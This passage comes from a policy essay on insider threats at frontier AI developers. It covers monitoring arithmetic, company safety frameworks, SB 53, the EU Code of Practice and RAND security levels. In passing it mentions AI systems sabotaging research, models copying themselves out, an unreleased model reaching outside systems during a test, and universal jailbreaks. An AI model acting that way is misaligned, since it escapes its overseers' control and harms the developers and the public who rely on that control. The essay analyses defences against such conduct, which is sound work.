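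The false alarm rate has a much larger effect than the detection rate on whether a company's investigators can trust an alert. Even if the program caught the thief every time, only 3.2 percent of alerts would be correct. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 instead would raise that share to 23 percent. A company may nonetheless be tempted to buy the program that detects the most thieves.

A second signal helps for the same reason. Before any alert, the odds that a given employee is the thief are 1 to 2,999. The program is 90 times as likely to flag a thief as an honest employee, so an alert raises the odds to 90 to 2,999, or about 1 to 33. If an independent check with the same accuracy also flags that employee, the odds rise by another factor of 90, to about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 73 percent.

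| Method | Chance of flagging the thief | Honest staff flagged each month | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 30 | 3% |
| One check with a tenth of the false alarms | 90% | 3 | 23% |
| Two independent checks | 81% | 0.3 | 73% |
| Two checks that often make the same mistake | 81% | 15 | 5% |
| One decoy document | 30% | 0.3 | 50% |

If the company requires both alerts, it misses the thief 19 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The checks also have to be independent. An engineer who changes teams may open unfamiliar documents and copy a lot of code in the same week, which could set off both checks for the same innocent reason. The fourth row assumes that half the honest staff flagged by one check also set off the other, which removes nearly all of the benefit.

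Better second signals come from unrelated sources, such as a colleague's concern, an undisclosed directorship or a badge record that doesn't match a laptop's location. In the decoy row, only 30 percent of thieves are assumed to open the file in a given month, compared with one in 10,000 honest employees. A decoy can therefore miss most thieves and still produce alerts that are more useful than the first program's.

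These figures also apply only when someone is stealing. In a month when nobody is, every alert is false, including those supported by two signals. An alert is a reason to look further, and firing someone because of an alert alone would usually be unjust. Google made the opposite mistake when it interviewed Ding. It had a real alert and a plausible excuse, and it found the older uploads only after it searched further back.

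### When an employee leaves

Many known thieves stole material shortly before leaving, so a resignation is a useful second signal. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 employees leave in a month, and the thief is one of them. If the company runs its first program on only those 30, it can expect about 0.3 false alarms, and an alert has about a three-in-four chance of being right. The check will miss anyone who steals without planning to leave soon. Ding's main uploads ended more than seven months before he resigned, so a search of only the previous 30 days would have missed them.

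A thorough leaving procedure might run as follows:

1. The manager tells the security team on the day the employee resigns.
2. The team reviews the person's recent downloads, uploads and copies of code. For someone with access to the most valuable research, it goes back a year or more.
3. The company reduces the person's access to what they need to finish or hand over their work.
4. On the last day, it collects all devices and cancels accounts, keys, access tokens and connected apps.
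5. At a final interview, someone explains which information the person must still keep secret and asks whether they have any of it at home.

If xAI had done a review on the day Li resigned, it might have found the alleged copying two weeks sooner. The files would already have been gone, but the company could have gone to court before he had much time to use or share them. A signed promise is less useful because it can be false, as Ding's was and as prosecutors say Samaneh Ghandali's was, but it may help in court later.

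Dismissals need more care, because the company chooses the date and the employee may be angry. Security staff usually want to cut off access before the person hears the news. Shaw and Sellers's critical-path model suggests that a humiliating exit can provoke an attack, so the company has reason to treat the person decently while it cancels their accounts. Contractors' departures are easy to overlook, since the staffing firm may know that someone has left days before the developer does.

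No procedure can remove what a researcher remembers. California, where most of the large American developers have their headquarters, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. British law allows reasonable ones, and Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some staff in Britain on full pay for up to a year before they could work for a rival. By then, many of the techniques they remember will be out of date. The practice is expensive, and it keeps skilled researchers idle even if they never intended to reveal anything.

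### Objections to watching employees

These methods require employers to collect detailed records of thousands of honest people's work. Messages and search histories can reveal an illness, a job hunt or a union campaign. Remote work makes monitoring more intrusive, because software that records screens or locations will also pick up parts of the employee's home life. Europe sets firmer limits than the United States. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages on a work account. The judges asked, among other things, whether the employer had told him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring.

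A developer can reduce the harm by monitoring access to its most valuable research instead of everything its staff do. Counting how many restricted files someone opens does not require reading their messages. If an investigator needs to read them, someone outside the investigator's team can approve the request. The developer should also log who looks at the monitoring records, because a dishonest investigator could misuse them.

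Surveillance may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those whose employers monitored them were more likely to break workplace rules. The survey couldn't show whether monitoring caused the rule-breaking, since employers may monitor staff they already distrust. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees, and the half who were told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. The researchers thought people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct, and found the effect was weaker when people considered their treatment fair. Cheating on a short task is very different from selling a training method, but the findings are a reason to explain the monitoring and apply it to executives too.

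Trust directly improves security because colleagues discover many thefts. An employee who expects a report to ruin a friend's career may stay silent, but might speak up if most reports led to help with debts or stress. A company that treats every mistake as a possible crime will also hear about fewer mistakes. This matters because careless staff probably leak more than malicious ones.

Whistleblowers have more specific grounds for concern. An employee who believes their company is hiding a danger may collect documents from outside their own project and contact a journalist or regulator. In the logs, this can look much like theft. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it accused of leaking, after he had criticised its security to the board, and outsiders could not tell which kind of case it was. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open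 letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and to stop retaliating against them.

Companies can argue that a spy may also claim to be a whistleblower, so they cannot exempt everyone who makes that claim. American law partly addresses this problem. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. The act does not give the same protection to disclosures to a newspaper. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers.

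The people who run such a channel need to be independent of the managers whom employees might report, and the security team should not be able to see who has used it. An investigator who finds that a suspect has contacted a regulator should pass that part of the case to an independent lawyer. These rules will sometimes slow the investigation of a real thief who makes a report as cover, but the company can still stop that person from copying files while the lawyer examines the complaint.

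Monitoring can also turn into suspicion by nationality. Ding is Chinese, Alfozan is Saudi and the Ghandali case involves Iran, but these cases are not a good reason for a developer to watch employees from those countries most closely. Prosecutors choose where to look, so the nationalities in their cases are not a representative sample of thieves. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018, concentrated on theft and espionage linked to China. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in 2022 after complaints that it had created a perception of bias.

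Nationality is also a weak signal, by the earlier arithmetic. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 employees come from countries the company worries about, and the company knows the thief is one of them. The first monitoring program would still flag six honest people from that group each month, and an alert would be right only 13 percent of the time. The company cannot actually know this, and if it monitored only that group, it would miss a thief from any other country.

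Some governments put pressure on their citizens abroad, including through relatives at home, and a developer would be careless to ignore this. It can ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions about outside employment, foreign funding and approaches from governments. Ding's undisclosed company would have breached such a disclosure rule whatever his nationality. The developer can also offer confidential help to anyone a government threatens, because an employee who expects to lose their job for admitting that an official has contacted their parents has a strong reason to say nothing.

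## What developers and governments have committed to

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how strictly to vet, monitor and restrict their staff. Since 2023 the largest have published frameworks explaining how they will control dangerous models and protect the models' weights. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that such frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

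### Five company frameworks

A typical framework lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and pairs each with the protections a model needs once it has that capability. Security is one of these protections because a thief could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. The companies therefore wrote their security promises mainly to keep weights away from people who would misuse them, and much less to keep training methods away from competitors.

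Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For today's models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out the company's approach to severe risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry triggers a set of security controls. A "Critical" model needs further safeguards even during development, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, found the details vague or missing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, applies parts of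 this approach to legal requirements in California and Europe. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation.

In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company was also preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

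The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, ties its protections to RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could automate it. In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta restricts a dangerous model to a small team and promises to protect it against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition gives Meta a good deal of discretion. In its August 2025 framework, xAI says its security is enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its "critical model information".

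| Framework | Assets | Attackers | Insiders | Remote work and suppliers | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Weights | Most attackers not working for a state | Only those without access to systems that process weights | Cloud partners need equivalent controls | Yearly check of procedures; review of risk reports in some cases |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Mainly models | Not tied to a RAND level | Access limited by job | Device checks; software supply chain | Independent security audits |
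| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weights | Depends on the RAND level | Through RAND's levels, from SL3 | No specific promise | Consults outsiders where it thinks appropriate |
| Meta, February 2025 | High-risk models | Hackers in general | Access limited to a small team | No specific promise | Outside experts help assess risks |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Critical model information" | Motivated non-state attackers | No separate promise | No specific promise | May show more detail to outside experts and governments |

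Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have revised their frameworks since the dates shown. Companies may also have stronger protections than they promise in public.

None of the five sets a rule about where employees may work. Anthropic comes closest to addressing commercial software, recommending that the whole industry take precautions against opportunistic theft of weights, such as "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". A company that followed this advice would require central approval for connected apps like Drift, the sales tool whose stolen tokens exposed hundreds of companies' data in 2025.

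Anthropic's plans for protecting research secrets are mostly non-binding. In October 2024 it described several clearance levels, with separate permissions for material such as "training techniques and hyperparameters" (settings chosen before training). It also planned decoys that looked like model weights, regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices, and an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks. The sweeps are the measure most relevant to the recorder that OpenAI's staff found in a conference room two years later. Anthropic (2026) still lists all these measures on its policy page, labelled as a non-binding description.

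Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a February list of possible security projects. These included a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs and an attempt to identify the company's most valuable algorithmic secrets and find ways to protect them better. By April Anthropic had instead chosen the prototype of a highly secure research environment, which was on the list, and the check on where a model's output came from, which was not. It may be working on vetting and algorithmic secrets anyway, but neither is a separate goal on the October roadmap.

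The roadmap does have a goal that would affect every researcher. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". Nearly all the people whose work the AI examines will be honest, so here too even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

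### Basic and sophisticated insiders

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The new version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

Anthropic distinguished basic from sophisticated insider risk by a person's access, not their skill. It defined basic insider risk as risk from someone who has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insider risk comes from someone who has permanent access to such systems or can request temporary access. An expert hacker in the finance department with no such access would therefore be a basic insider.

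The standard still covered employees who would have to break into a system to take the weights. It left out employees who can request access, who are the best placed to take them because they may need only a plausible reason and a colleague's approval. Anthropic kept its controls on these employees but stopped promising that the controls would be strong enough.

Anthropic gave two reasons in the policy's changelog, one for each of the dangers that could trigger ASL-3:

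- For chemical and biological weapons, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording prompts that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Only a relatively small number of employees could steal a model, so they did not change the risk much.
- For AI systems that do AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the systems themselves, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

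The first reason is weaker than it looks. The number of people able to steal the weights affects how likely a leak is, but a single employee who posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model, as happened when someone with approved access apparently leaked Meta's LLaMA. Anthropic has better grounds for thinking that few employees would want to do this, and that the many people looking for jailbreaks are more likely to succeed first.

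Despite the exclusion, Anthropic still promised strong protection against criminal groups, and criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account. If many engineers can request access to the weights, the company has to stop a criminal who is using one of their accounts, even though it makes no promise about the engineer. Device checks and hardware keys would stop some of these criminals. A second person's approval has to work equally well against the criminal and the engineer.

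### Habryka's argument about cloud providers

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. He had sent the company an earlier version a month or two before. The argument concerned the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Claude for their customers:

1. Version 2.2 promised that Anthropic would be "highly protected" against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.
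2. Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres that belong to these three companies, two of which also develop leading AI models.
3. If a senior executive approved the theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited access to the machines, for instance by altering the entry logs.
4. A competent team with that access could read the weights from a server's memory. Anthropic had itself published a paper on what it would take to prevent this, and Habryka believed that most of the measures were not yet standard in data centres.
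5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against espionage teams at these three companies, although it had promised protection against such teams in general.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it at about 50 percent, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6 percent. He complained that a policy means little if the company can break it without anyone objecting, though he did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless.

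Other people in the discussion thought the idea far-fetched because a company caught stealing a customer's model would face criminal charges and enormous losses. Habryka replied with a hypothetical case in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude raised the company's chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the chance of being caught was 10 percent. The theft would then be worth 3 percent of the company's value on average, so it would be profitable if discovery cost the company less than 30 percent of its value. The calculation leaves out the executives' fear of prison, which is probably the stronger deterrent. Habryka agreed that the theft did not look worthwhile at the time, but pointed out that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions for a smaller gain.

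Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied everywhere Anthropic's models ran, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka reported that Clinton had also told him, briefly, that the May 2025 change dealt with the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, first said that that change put the kind of theft Habryka described outside the policy's scope. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access. Habryka objected that nearly everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He thought the wider reading might extend the exclusion to 2,000 to 3,000 people, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers had assumed. He also thought it absurd that, under this reading, Anthropic could give its weights to a rival's chief executive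 and then call that person an insider.

Karnofsky then narrowed his position, saying he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. He thought Anthropic still had to protect the weights from partners' staff who had physical access to the machines but no permission to read the weights. His impression was that it did, though he said this was not his decision and he did not know all the details.

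This clarification helped Habryka's case in one way, because it meant the promise again covered most data-centre staff. The remaining factual question was whether those staff could extract the weights. Another participant argued that they could not, since Amazon had designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, could read a customer's data, and an outside security firm had found no gaps in that claim. Habryka thought a skilled team with unlimited time at the hardware would still find a way to access the data.

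Outsiders cannot settle this, because they don't know which protections Anthropic's partners use. Amazon's design is good evidence against theft by a lone technician, but weaker evidence against theft by a team with an executive's support, because such a team could alter the hardware or the logs. Habryka did show that the policy's wording was unclear on an important point, since two Anthropic employees defended it on different grounds and one changed his interpretation during the discussion.

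### What the third version changed

Karnofsky had said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that removed the detailed ASL-3 standard, so the policy no longer contains the list of attackers Habryka had relied on.

In the *Risk Report* it published that month, Anthropic again left sophisticated insiders out of scope, defining them as those who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights". It still named corporate espionage among the threats that its security programme is meant to stop. The ambiguity about cloud providers' staff therefore remains.

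Anthropic's reason for the exclusion changed, however. In 2025 it said the models' capabilities did not warrant protection against such insiders. In February 2026 it said that stopping them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later explanation is more candid and gives readers more cause for concern.

The third version also makes a breach harder to identify. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded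 that the company now promises to make a good argument for safety and judges for itself whether it has done so.

Anthropic's advice to the industry is much stricter than its own commitment. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, it says, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would mean restricting everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and probably security at about SL4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this alone, because a company that stopped to meet the standard might fall behind less careful rivals. It thinks AI could be able to automate such work as soon as early 2027, several months before Anthropic's July deadline for broadly hardening its own systems.

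The policy gives outsiders a larger but still limited role. About once a year, another organisation checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures work. A full outside review of a *Risk Report* is compulsory only if the report covers a model that meets the threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that the public cannot judge its conclusions. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request a review. Reviewers would read the full report and question the company, but would not test its security by trying to break into its network.

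Version 3.4 reduced the number of people at Anthropic who must see a completely unredacted *Risk Report*. The company had previously shared it with all staff who had ordinary clearance, and now has to share it with at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive for wider circulation, especially as the company was growing. The change protects secrets from insiders, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

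### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework.

The framework has to cover how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", which includes insiders. The law does not set a minimum level of security or list required controls, so a developer that described modest precautions and kept to them could comply. It also does not require a company to protect its research secrets.

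Under California's SB 53, a company that breaks its framework may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that only just meets the law's revenue threshold. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53, so California can enforce the promises in it. Anthropic uses a separate document for this, so breaking a promise found only in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would not automatically be illegal. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so neither company can freely misdescribe its protections.

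Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it under this rule.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and the buildings and machines that hold them. This requirement has been binding since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million,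 far more than SB 53's limit for a single violation.

The act does not define "adequate". In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the act and may have to show in another way that its security is adequate.

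Companies that follow the security chapter set a goal naming the attackers they intend to stop. The goal has to include outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders. The chapter then lists measures against insiders:

- background checks on employees and contractors who can reach unreleased weights, or might reasonably be able to
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
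- checks for tampering with training data

The chapter counts AI models as possible insiders, which explains the third measure. It covers people more specifically than SB 53 does and makes no general exception for employees who already have access to the weights. A signatory would have difficulty reconciling the text with a goal that left out all such employees. A signatory can still replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

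The Code's reporting rule is stricter than California's. A signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the model's weights, within five days of learning about it, even if nobody has been hurt. The first report goes to regulators, so the public may not hear of the theft.

Neither the act nor the Code does much to protect research secrets. The listed measures focus on weights and the systems around them. Some, such as protection against phishing, also make it harder to steal a training method, but a company could follow the chapter and still let every employee read every research document.

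### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Deadlines followed in December 2026, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

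The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The audits will reveal more about insider risk if the standards cover research access and staff monitoring as well as model behaviour, and if auditors may test the controls themselves and publish what they find. An auditor who only checked that a company had a written policy on insiders would have found nothing wrong in many of the cases described earlier.

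| Rule | Binding | Research secrets | Insiders | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | No | Yes, for unreleased weights | No compulsory audit |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Not directly | Not by name | The Commission can investigate |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but it helps to show compliance with the act | Mostly no | Yes, including contractors | Outside security reviews in some cases |
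| White House accord | No | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| Companies' own frameworks | Only where a law requires a company to follow them | Rarely | Varies | Varies |

Trade secret law gives developers a further reason to guard their research, because courts treat information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. A company that does not take those steps does not violate that law, but it loses its trade secret claim against anyone who steals the information.

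### Outside estimates of developers' security

Developers seldom say which security level they meet on RAND's scale, so the available ratings are outsiders' judgements. Nobody has published an audit that assigns a frontier developer a level.

In a talk on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun parts of SL4, and that others were much lower. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, called this her own estimate and said the companies had not made such information public. She is well placed to judge because she co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry working out how American developers could reach SL5. But she did not say which companies were at each level or how she had assessed them.

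She also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common. If she was right, theft from an employee's home could have exposed a model at those companies, and limits on data leaving the data centre would not have helped.

A year later, in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at broadly SL3. The essay appeared after the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April. It relies on published documents and known incidents, including the OpenAI breach of 2023 and the accidental release of Claude Code's source. None of these incidents involved stolen weights, so they reveal little about how well the companies protect their models. The essay also identifies a few measures that belong to a higher level. Anthropic's rule that laptops may run only approved programs is part of SL4. Its egress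 limits are a step towards SL4, which requires enforcing them in hardware instead of through network settings.

The two estimates suggest some progress between 2025 and 2026, but they are too rough to measure it, because different people made them with different information and each described the industry as a whole. A single number also doesn't show differences within a company, which might have excellent protection against hackers and very little against its own engineers.

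RAND intends SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. Anthropic has said that it does not yet have the security to stop insiders who can reach its weights, so by its own account it falls short of SL3 against some of its own staff. Its defences against outsiders may well be at SL3 or higher.

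## Separating teams and ending remote work: protection and cost

A developer can better protect itself against its own staff, or against a thief using a staff account, by limiting what each person learns and where they may work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both measures in their insight security levels (ISLs). Compartmentalization begins at ISL2, but the limits on where people work become strict only at ISL4.

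### Working life from ISL2 to ISL5

At ISL2, employees would notice few changes and could still work from home. Managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to explain why. The company manages the phones and laptops that can access its research, and it forbids staff from discussing sensitive methods by text message or personal email.

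At ISL3 the company turns these habits into formal compartments. Each compartment has a codeword that gives no clue to its contents, a list of the people who may enter it, and its own confidentiality agreement. Staff can't use personal devices for research, and they need special permission to use a USB drive. They have to lock away their notes when they finish work, and the security team makes random checks. An employee could still work from home on a company laptop, but the company would have trouble checking what is on their desk at home. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think security-conscious defence contractors already have similar measures.

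ISL4 effectively ends home working for people who handle protected research, because it allows remote access only from "approved, static office locations". An engineer could therefore use a protected system in California from the company's London office, but not from a hotel or, apparently, from home. In the office, staff leave their phones outside secure areas, work without Wi-Fi and may have their bags searched on the way out. The company also approves their foreign trips, reviews their papers and social media posts, and asks about relationships that could expose them to pressure. Its security team may compare building-entry records with their travel and the content of their messages.

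Engineers who work with sensitive insights at ISL4 also can't use AI coding assistants that send code to an outside company. Most businesses would find this expensive, but a frontier developer can run its own model inside its protected network. Compulsory holidays and job rotation could be more awkward because they partly undermine compartmentalization. A colleague who takes over someone's job may notice misconduct, but also learns the secrets that person worked with.

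ISL5 bans all remote work on protected insights, and staff may not discuss them outside approved secure sites. Each person can belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments and may have to wait before moving to another. To reduce unsupervised contact with outsiders, the company can forbid some staff to travel to certain places, and it might require them to live at the site or next to it.

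A developer can choose a different level for each insight. It could therefore use ISL5 for one project and ISL2 for the rest of its research, and its payroll staff could still work from home.

### One researcher and three teams

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training method depends on the data mix. Suppose she also needs to ask the evaluation team which subjects the current model is weak in, and the architecture team how long a document the next model will be able to read.

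| Level | How Chen gets her answers | What a thief gets from her account |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens all three teams' files | Every team's files |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks three team leaders, who each send a summary | Her own team's files and three summaries |
| ISL3 | Someone on each team removes the secret details and sends a summary through a logged channel | Her own team's files and three less revealing summaries |
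| ISL4 | Two people on each team approve the summary, and each copy carries a mark that identifies her | The same material, in copies the company can trace |
| ISL5 | Administrators pass on her request; on each team, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff deliver it by hand | The same material, but only from inside a secure site |

Chen needs six approvals at ISL4, up from none at ISL1. If each team has an 80 percent chance of answering within a week, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is 51 percent. If their answers lead to one more question for each team, the chance that both rounds finish on time is 26 percent.

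Chen may also come under suspicion. At ISL3 the monitoring system raises an alert the first time material passes from one compartment to another, so her three requests could set off three alerts. The system also looks for people who request material from several compartments, because a spy would do that too. Honest researchers who combine ideas from different fields could therefore look the most suspicious.

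Separate summaries may also leave out what Chen most needs to know. The best mix of data might depend on how the training method and architecture interact, and at ISL5 there may be nobody on the three teams who knows enough about both to tell her. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem in AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas.

The company could put all four teams in one compartment. If each team has 25 members, 100 people would then know everything, and a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one of them. If each team had its own compartment, the service would need to recruit someone in each to learn everything. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be about one in 600. The service might not need all four, however, since the training method alone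 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing.

### The draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about buildings and staff at the highest security level. The Security Level 5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical side has grown to about 100 people, published the first version in March 2026. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to following it. The standard's site lists 43 controls and an update on 4 June.

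In the March version, the developer moves its most important AI work to a network with no connection to the outside world. Staff can reach this network only from "Red Zones", rooms built to standards based on those for US intelligence facilities. These rooms have soundproof walls and shielding against radio signals, and they have windows only where safety rules require them. Nobody may use a wireless device inside. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops a stranger from following an employee in.

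Researchers could work in San Francisco on computers in another state, for example, but only from a second Red Zone with an encrypted connection. The draft calls such zones "remote work locations", although an employee's home would almost certainly not meet the requirements.

The main internal barrier in the draft separates the model weights from the rest of the secure network, whereas RAND's insight levels also separate research teams from one another. Inside the area that holds the weights, people must test code and get it digitally signed before running it. Researchers can experiment more freely elsewhere on the network. If the company added no further compartments, Chen could get answers from all three teams more easily than at ISL5, although she would have to enter a windowless room to ask. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare, so a later version might include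 more barriers between teams.

Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the top two levels also have interviews. From level three, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. For staff at level five, some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

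Only people at level five may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Suppose 200 researchers need to work there and 40 have reached level five. Each of the 40 would have to watch four colleagues all day, leaving little time for their own research. The company would probably have to clear nearly everyone who regularly worked there, including many people who didn't need access to the weights.

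### Preparation and government help

A developer could probably ban personal devices or make its chat channels private within weeks. Secure buildings take much longer, and a company cannot add some protections to AI chips once the manufacturer has finished designing them. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the higher security levels to start early on buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks.

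To make up for the limits of private vetting, Thiergart and colleagues suggest developers might need classified government contracts, an arrangement for sharing information, or new laws. They have not settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard or how much monitoring California's privacy laws would allow.

RAND's ISL5 would restrict some insights to people cleared by a single country. In the United States, clearances are generally open only to citizens, and a top-secret clearance took roughly eight months in 2024. This could severely limit recruitment. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among top researchers working in the United States, about 37 percent had earned their first degree there and 38 percent in China. Where someone studied is an imperfect guide to their citizenship, but many of these researchers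 would probably not qualify for a clearance.

Someone also has to decide whether a building is secure. Officials must inspect and approve every American facility for handling intelligence information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010). Once one intelligence agency has approved a facility, the others accept it. Under the draft SL5 standard, the developer's own head of security could approve its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this would give, since that person would work for the company that had paid for the building.

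The requirements for data centres are more practical. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already build highly secure centres for running finished models, using proven technology. Research is harder to isolate because people have to exchange ideas about it.

Governments have only begun to set standards. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres and recommended developing one in stages. In July 2026 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a draft analysis of threats to AI infrastructure, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and invited comments until 25 September. Both documents are mainly about machines, so they would not resolve the questions about vetting researchers.

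### What developers do in their offices now

Developers have already separated some of their staff. According to Constantin, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI used turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its offices. OpenAI also keeps its private meeting rooms apart from those open to visitors, with different access rules for each. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

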